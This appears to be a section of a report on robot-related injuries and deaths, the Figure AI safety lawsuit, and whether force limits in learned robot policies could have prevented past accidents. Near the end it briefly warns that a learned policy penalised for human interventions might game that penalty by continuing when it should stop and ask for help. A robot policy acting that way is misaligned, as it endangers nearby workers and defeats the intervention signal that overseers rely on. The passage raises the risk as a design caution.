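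The label "unsafe behaviour" can also hide a missing safeguard. If a worker reaches in to remove a stuck part and the robot restarts, an investigator can blame the reach, the lack of an interlock on the gate, or a production target that discouraged stopping the line. All three may have contributed. Blaming the reach is the least useful explanation for someone designing a learned policy, because people will keep reaching for stuck parts and the robot has to be safe when they do.

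### People inside the machine's space

The first known robot-related death in the US occurred in 1979 at a car plant in Michigan. A worker had climbed into the storage racks to fetch parts by hand when the arm of a parts-retrieval robot struck him. The robot kept working, and Layne reports that nobody found him for 30 minutes. The system had no effective way to detect a person in its path or a collision with one.

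In 1984 a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, also describe overridden safety systems and a pinch point, which is a gap that closes as the machine moves. The standard precaution is lockout, which means cutting the power and padlocking the switch so that nobody can turn the power back on while a person is inside.

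Layne summarises three later investigations of similar accidents, in which a machine seemed to be at rest but was set to move on a signal. In Nebraska, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform crushed a machine operator. In Michigan, an injection-moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools. In Washington State, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started moving again and crushed the worker.

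Accidents with mobile robots show why a limit on the arm alone is not enough. One Ohio worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. Washington's investigators also examined an accident with a demolition robot. A person steers this machine by remote control, so better training of learned policies would not have changed its movements. The investigators recommended, among other measures, having a second person watch the area for the operator.

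Nobody measured the contact force in these accidents. The injuries show that the load on the head or body was more than it could bear, but not by how much, so the cases can't be used to check the limits in ISO/TS 15066.

### A box-lifting robot and a chess robot

In November 2023 a robot killed a man in his forties at a produce distribution centre in South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and was checking a sensor on the robot, which lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. According to news reports, the arm grabbed him as if he were a box and pushed him against the conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

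No safeguard had cut the robot's power while a person was within its reach, and its sensors did not reliably distinguish a person from a box. The robot clamped him, and the specification limits clamping force to 65 N on the face and 140 N on the chest. He might well have survived if the robot had stopped and released its grip at those forces. But its job was to seize and lift whatever its sensors identified as a box, so the force limit would have had to work even when the robot had misidentified what it was holding.

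In the other case, at a tournament in Moscow in July 2022, a chess-playing robot trapped and broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The boy had started his next move before the robot had finished its own, and bystanders needed several seconds to free him. Chess officials said that he had broken the safety rules by moving too soon, although it is easy to foresee that a seven-year-old might do so. Their explanation is of the same kind as "unsafe behaviour" in the Korean statistics.

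A force limit would most clearly have helped in this case, because the task needs so little force. A chess piece of 50 grams weighs about 0.5 N. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, two gripper fingers can hold it by pressing with 0.5 N each, and ten times that is 5 N. The median pain threshold at an adult's fingertip in the Mainz study was 58 N. Nobody has comparable figures for children, but a cap of about 5 N on both the gripper and the downward push of the arm would have left a wide margin without slowing the robot's play.

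Neither robot is known to have been trained by reinforcement learning. The accidents are still relevant because a learned policy could plausibly make the same two errors: treating a person as an object, and continuing a movement when a hand arrives earlier than it did in training.

### The lawsuit over Figure AI's humanoids

The best-known dispute over a robot with learned control concerns alleged forces and near misses, not an injury. Robert Gruendel, who led product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Figure AI is a Californian company that builds humanoid robots for factories and homes. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) explains that the robots run Helix, the company's own vision-language-action model.

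Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* sets out Gruendel's main allegations. In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot allegedly produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and enough to fracture an adult's skull. During a malfunction, a robot allegedly punched a gash about 6 millimetres deep in a stainless-steel refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee. In another alleged near miss, a robot's kick came within two feet of a person's head. Gruendel also alleges that employees stood close to the robots without barriers, training or reliable emergency stops, and that the company dropped a certification for its emergency stop.

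The figure of "20 times" is hard to interpret without the test conditions and the pain threshold used. If the threshold was the specification's limit, 20 times would be 1,300 N for the face or 2,800 N for the chest or hand, both well above the roughly 660 N at which DLR's researchers expected an upper jaw to break. The measured force also depends on the stiffness of the measuring device. In the two-mass model, the same impact energy produces about 1.7 times as much force on a device as stiff as a hand as on one as soft as a chest.

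It would also help to know what was controlling the robot. A test in which engineers command the fastest possible punch measures what the hardware can do, whereas a punch that the learned model chose during a household task would be evidence about the policy. The allegations as Kalil reports them don't establish which kind of test this was, or whether the refrigerator incident began in the learned model, a lower-level controller or a faulty part.

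A Figure spokesperson said that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says that he received a raise and a positive review in the weeks before his dismissal on 2 September 2025. He says that the company gave a change in business direction as the reason, but that the real reason was his written complaints about safety. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the suit followed a funding round that valued Figure at $39 billion. Gruendel alleges in the suit that Figure, after securing that money, scaled back a safety plan it had shown to investors.

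As of early December 2026, no trial had tested any of these claims, according to Modern Robotics. A trial might not settle the engineering questions, because Gruendel is suing for retaliation and wrongful termination, and a court could decide why Figure dismissed him without deciding how hard its robots hit. Published impact tests that list the speed, pose, contact surface and measuring device for each blow would be better evidence of that force than a verdict.

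### Which accidents a force limit could have prevented

A force limit can help only if the robot's own movement caused the injury, which excludes a large part of the Ohio claims. Overexertion, such as lifting robot parts or repeatedly loading a machine, accounted for 222 claims, and falls, slips and trips for 114. In another 165, the person struck against an object or piece of equipment. The codes that best fit a robot hitting or trapping someone, "struck by" and "caught in", cover 445 claims, or 41%. The true share is probably lower, because "struck by" can include a dropped part or tool. At least 202 of the claims involved a robot that had no power at the time.

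Among the US deaths the potential is greater, since a robot moving under its own power hit or trapped the victim in at least 32 of the 41. But maintenance appears in 24 of the deaths, so at least 15 must have involved both. Whether a limit would have worked in those cases depends on where the engineer had put it:

| Accident | Immediate cause | Could a force limit have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan car plant, 1979 | No detection of a person in the racks | Only at speeds far too low for the work |
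| Die-casting cell, 1984 | Power on, safety systems overridden | Only if nobody could override it |
| Nebraska platform | Unexpected start | Only if it covered the platform |
| Michigan moulding machine | Unexpected start | Only if it covered the robot's automatic cycle |
| Washington forklift | Unexpected start during cleaning | Only if it covered the vehicle and its forks |
| Moscow chess robot, 2022 | Hand arrived early | Yes, at almost no cost |
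| South Korean produce plant, 2023 | Person taken for a box, power on | Probably, if it also covered the grip |

A limit built only into a trained policy protects people only while that policy controls the motors. A technician who drives the arm with a handheld control, or runs a test program, bypasses both the policy and its limit. Even when the policy is in control, it may respond badly to a person lying across the robot with a wrench, because ordinary training includes nothing like that. A filter in the motor controller can work in all of these cases, provided that the technician doesn't have to switch it off to do the repair. When the power is locked out, safety doesn't depend on the policy or the filter, but the technician still has to secure any arm or load that could fall.

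A force limit also restricts large robots to very low speeds. The specification's formula limits DLR's 235-kilogram robot to 0.11 metres per second when approaching a clamped chest, and its 2,350-kilogram robot to 0.02 metres per second. Braking distance could lower the safe speeds further. A factory that wants to run such a robot at full speed needs a fence or a reliable system for detecting people, whatever algorithm controls the arm.

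Learning could reduce maintenance accidents indirectly, by making robots jam less often. The success rate that AGIBOT reported for its humanoids implies about 6 failures in six days. A 99% success rate would have meant about 650, and each could have brought someone to the machine to clear a part or restart it. A reward that favours speed but causes more dropped or jammed parts therefore adds to the danger, even if the robot never presses too hard on anyone during normal work. A designer could penalise the policy for every human intervention, as long as the policy can't avoid the penalty by carrying on when it should stop and ask for help.

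Fences also help explain the pattern in the registers. Workers at conventional robots were hurt during repairs partly because repairs took them inside the fence. A robot that hands objects into a person's palm has to work without a fence, so people are within its reach all day. Contact during normal operation could then become the main source of injury, and force limits would matter much more than their small role in past accidents suggests. We can't predict from the records of caged robots how often that contact would cause harm, which is a reason to start recording hours, policy versions and minor injuries while there are still few unfenced robots.
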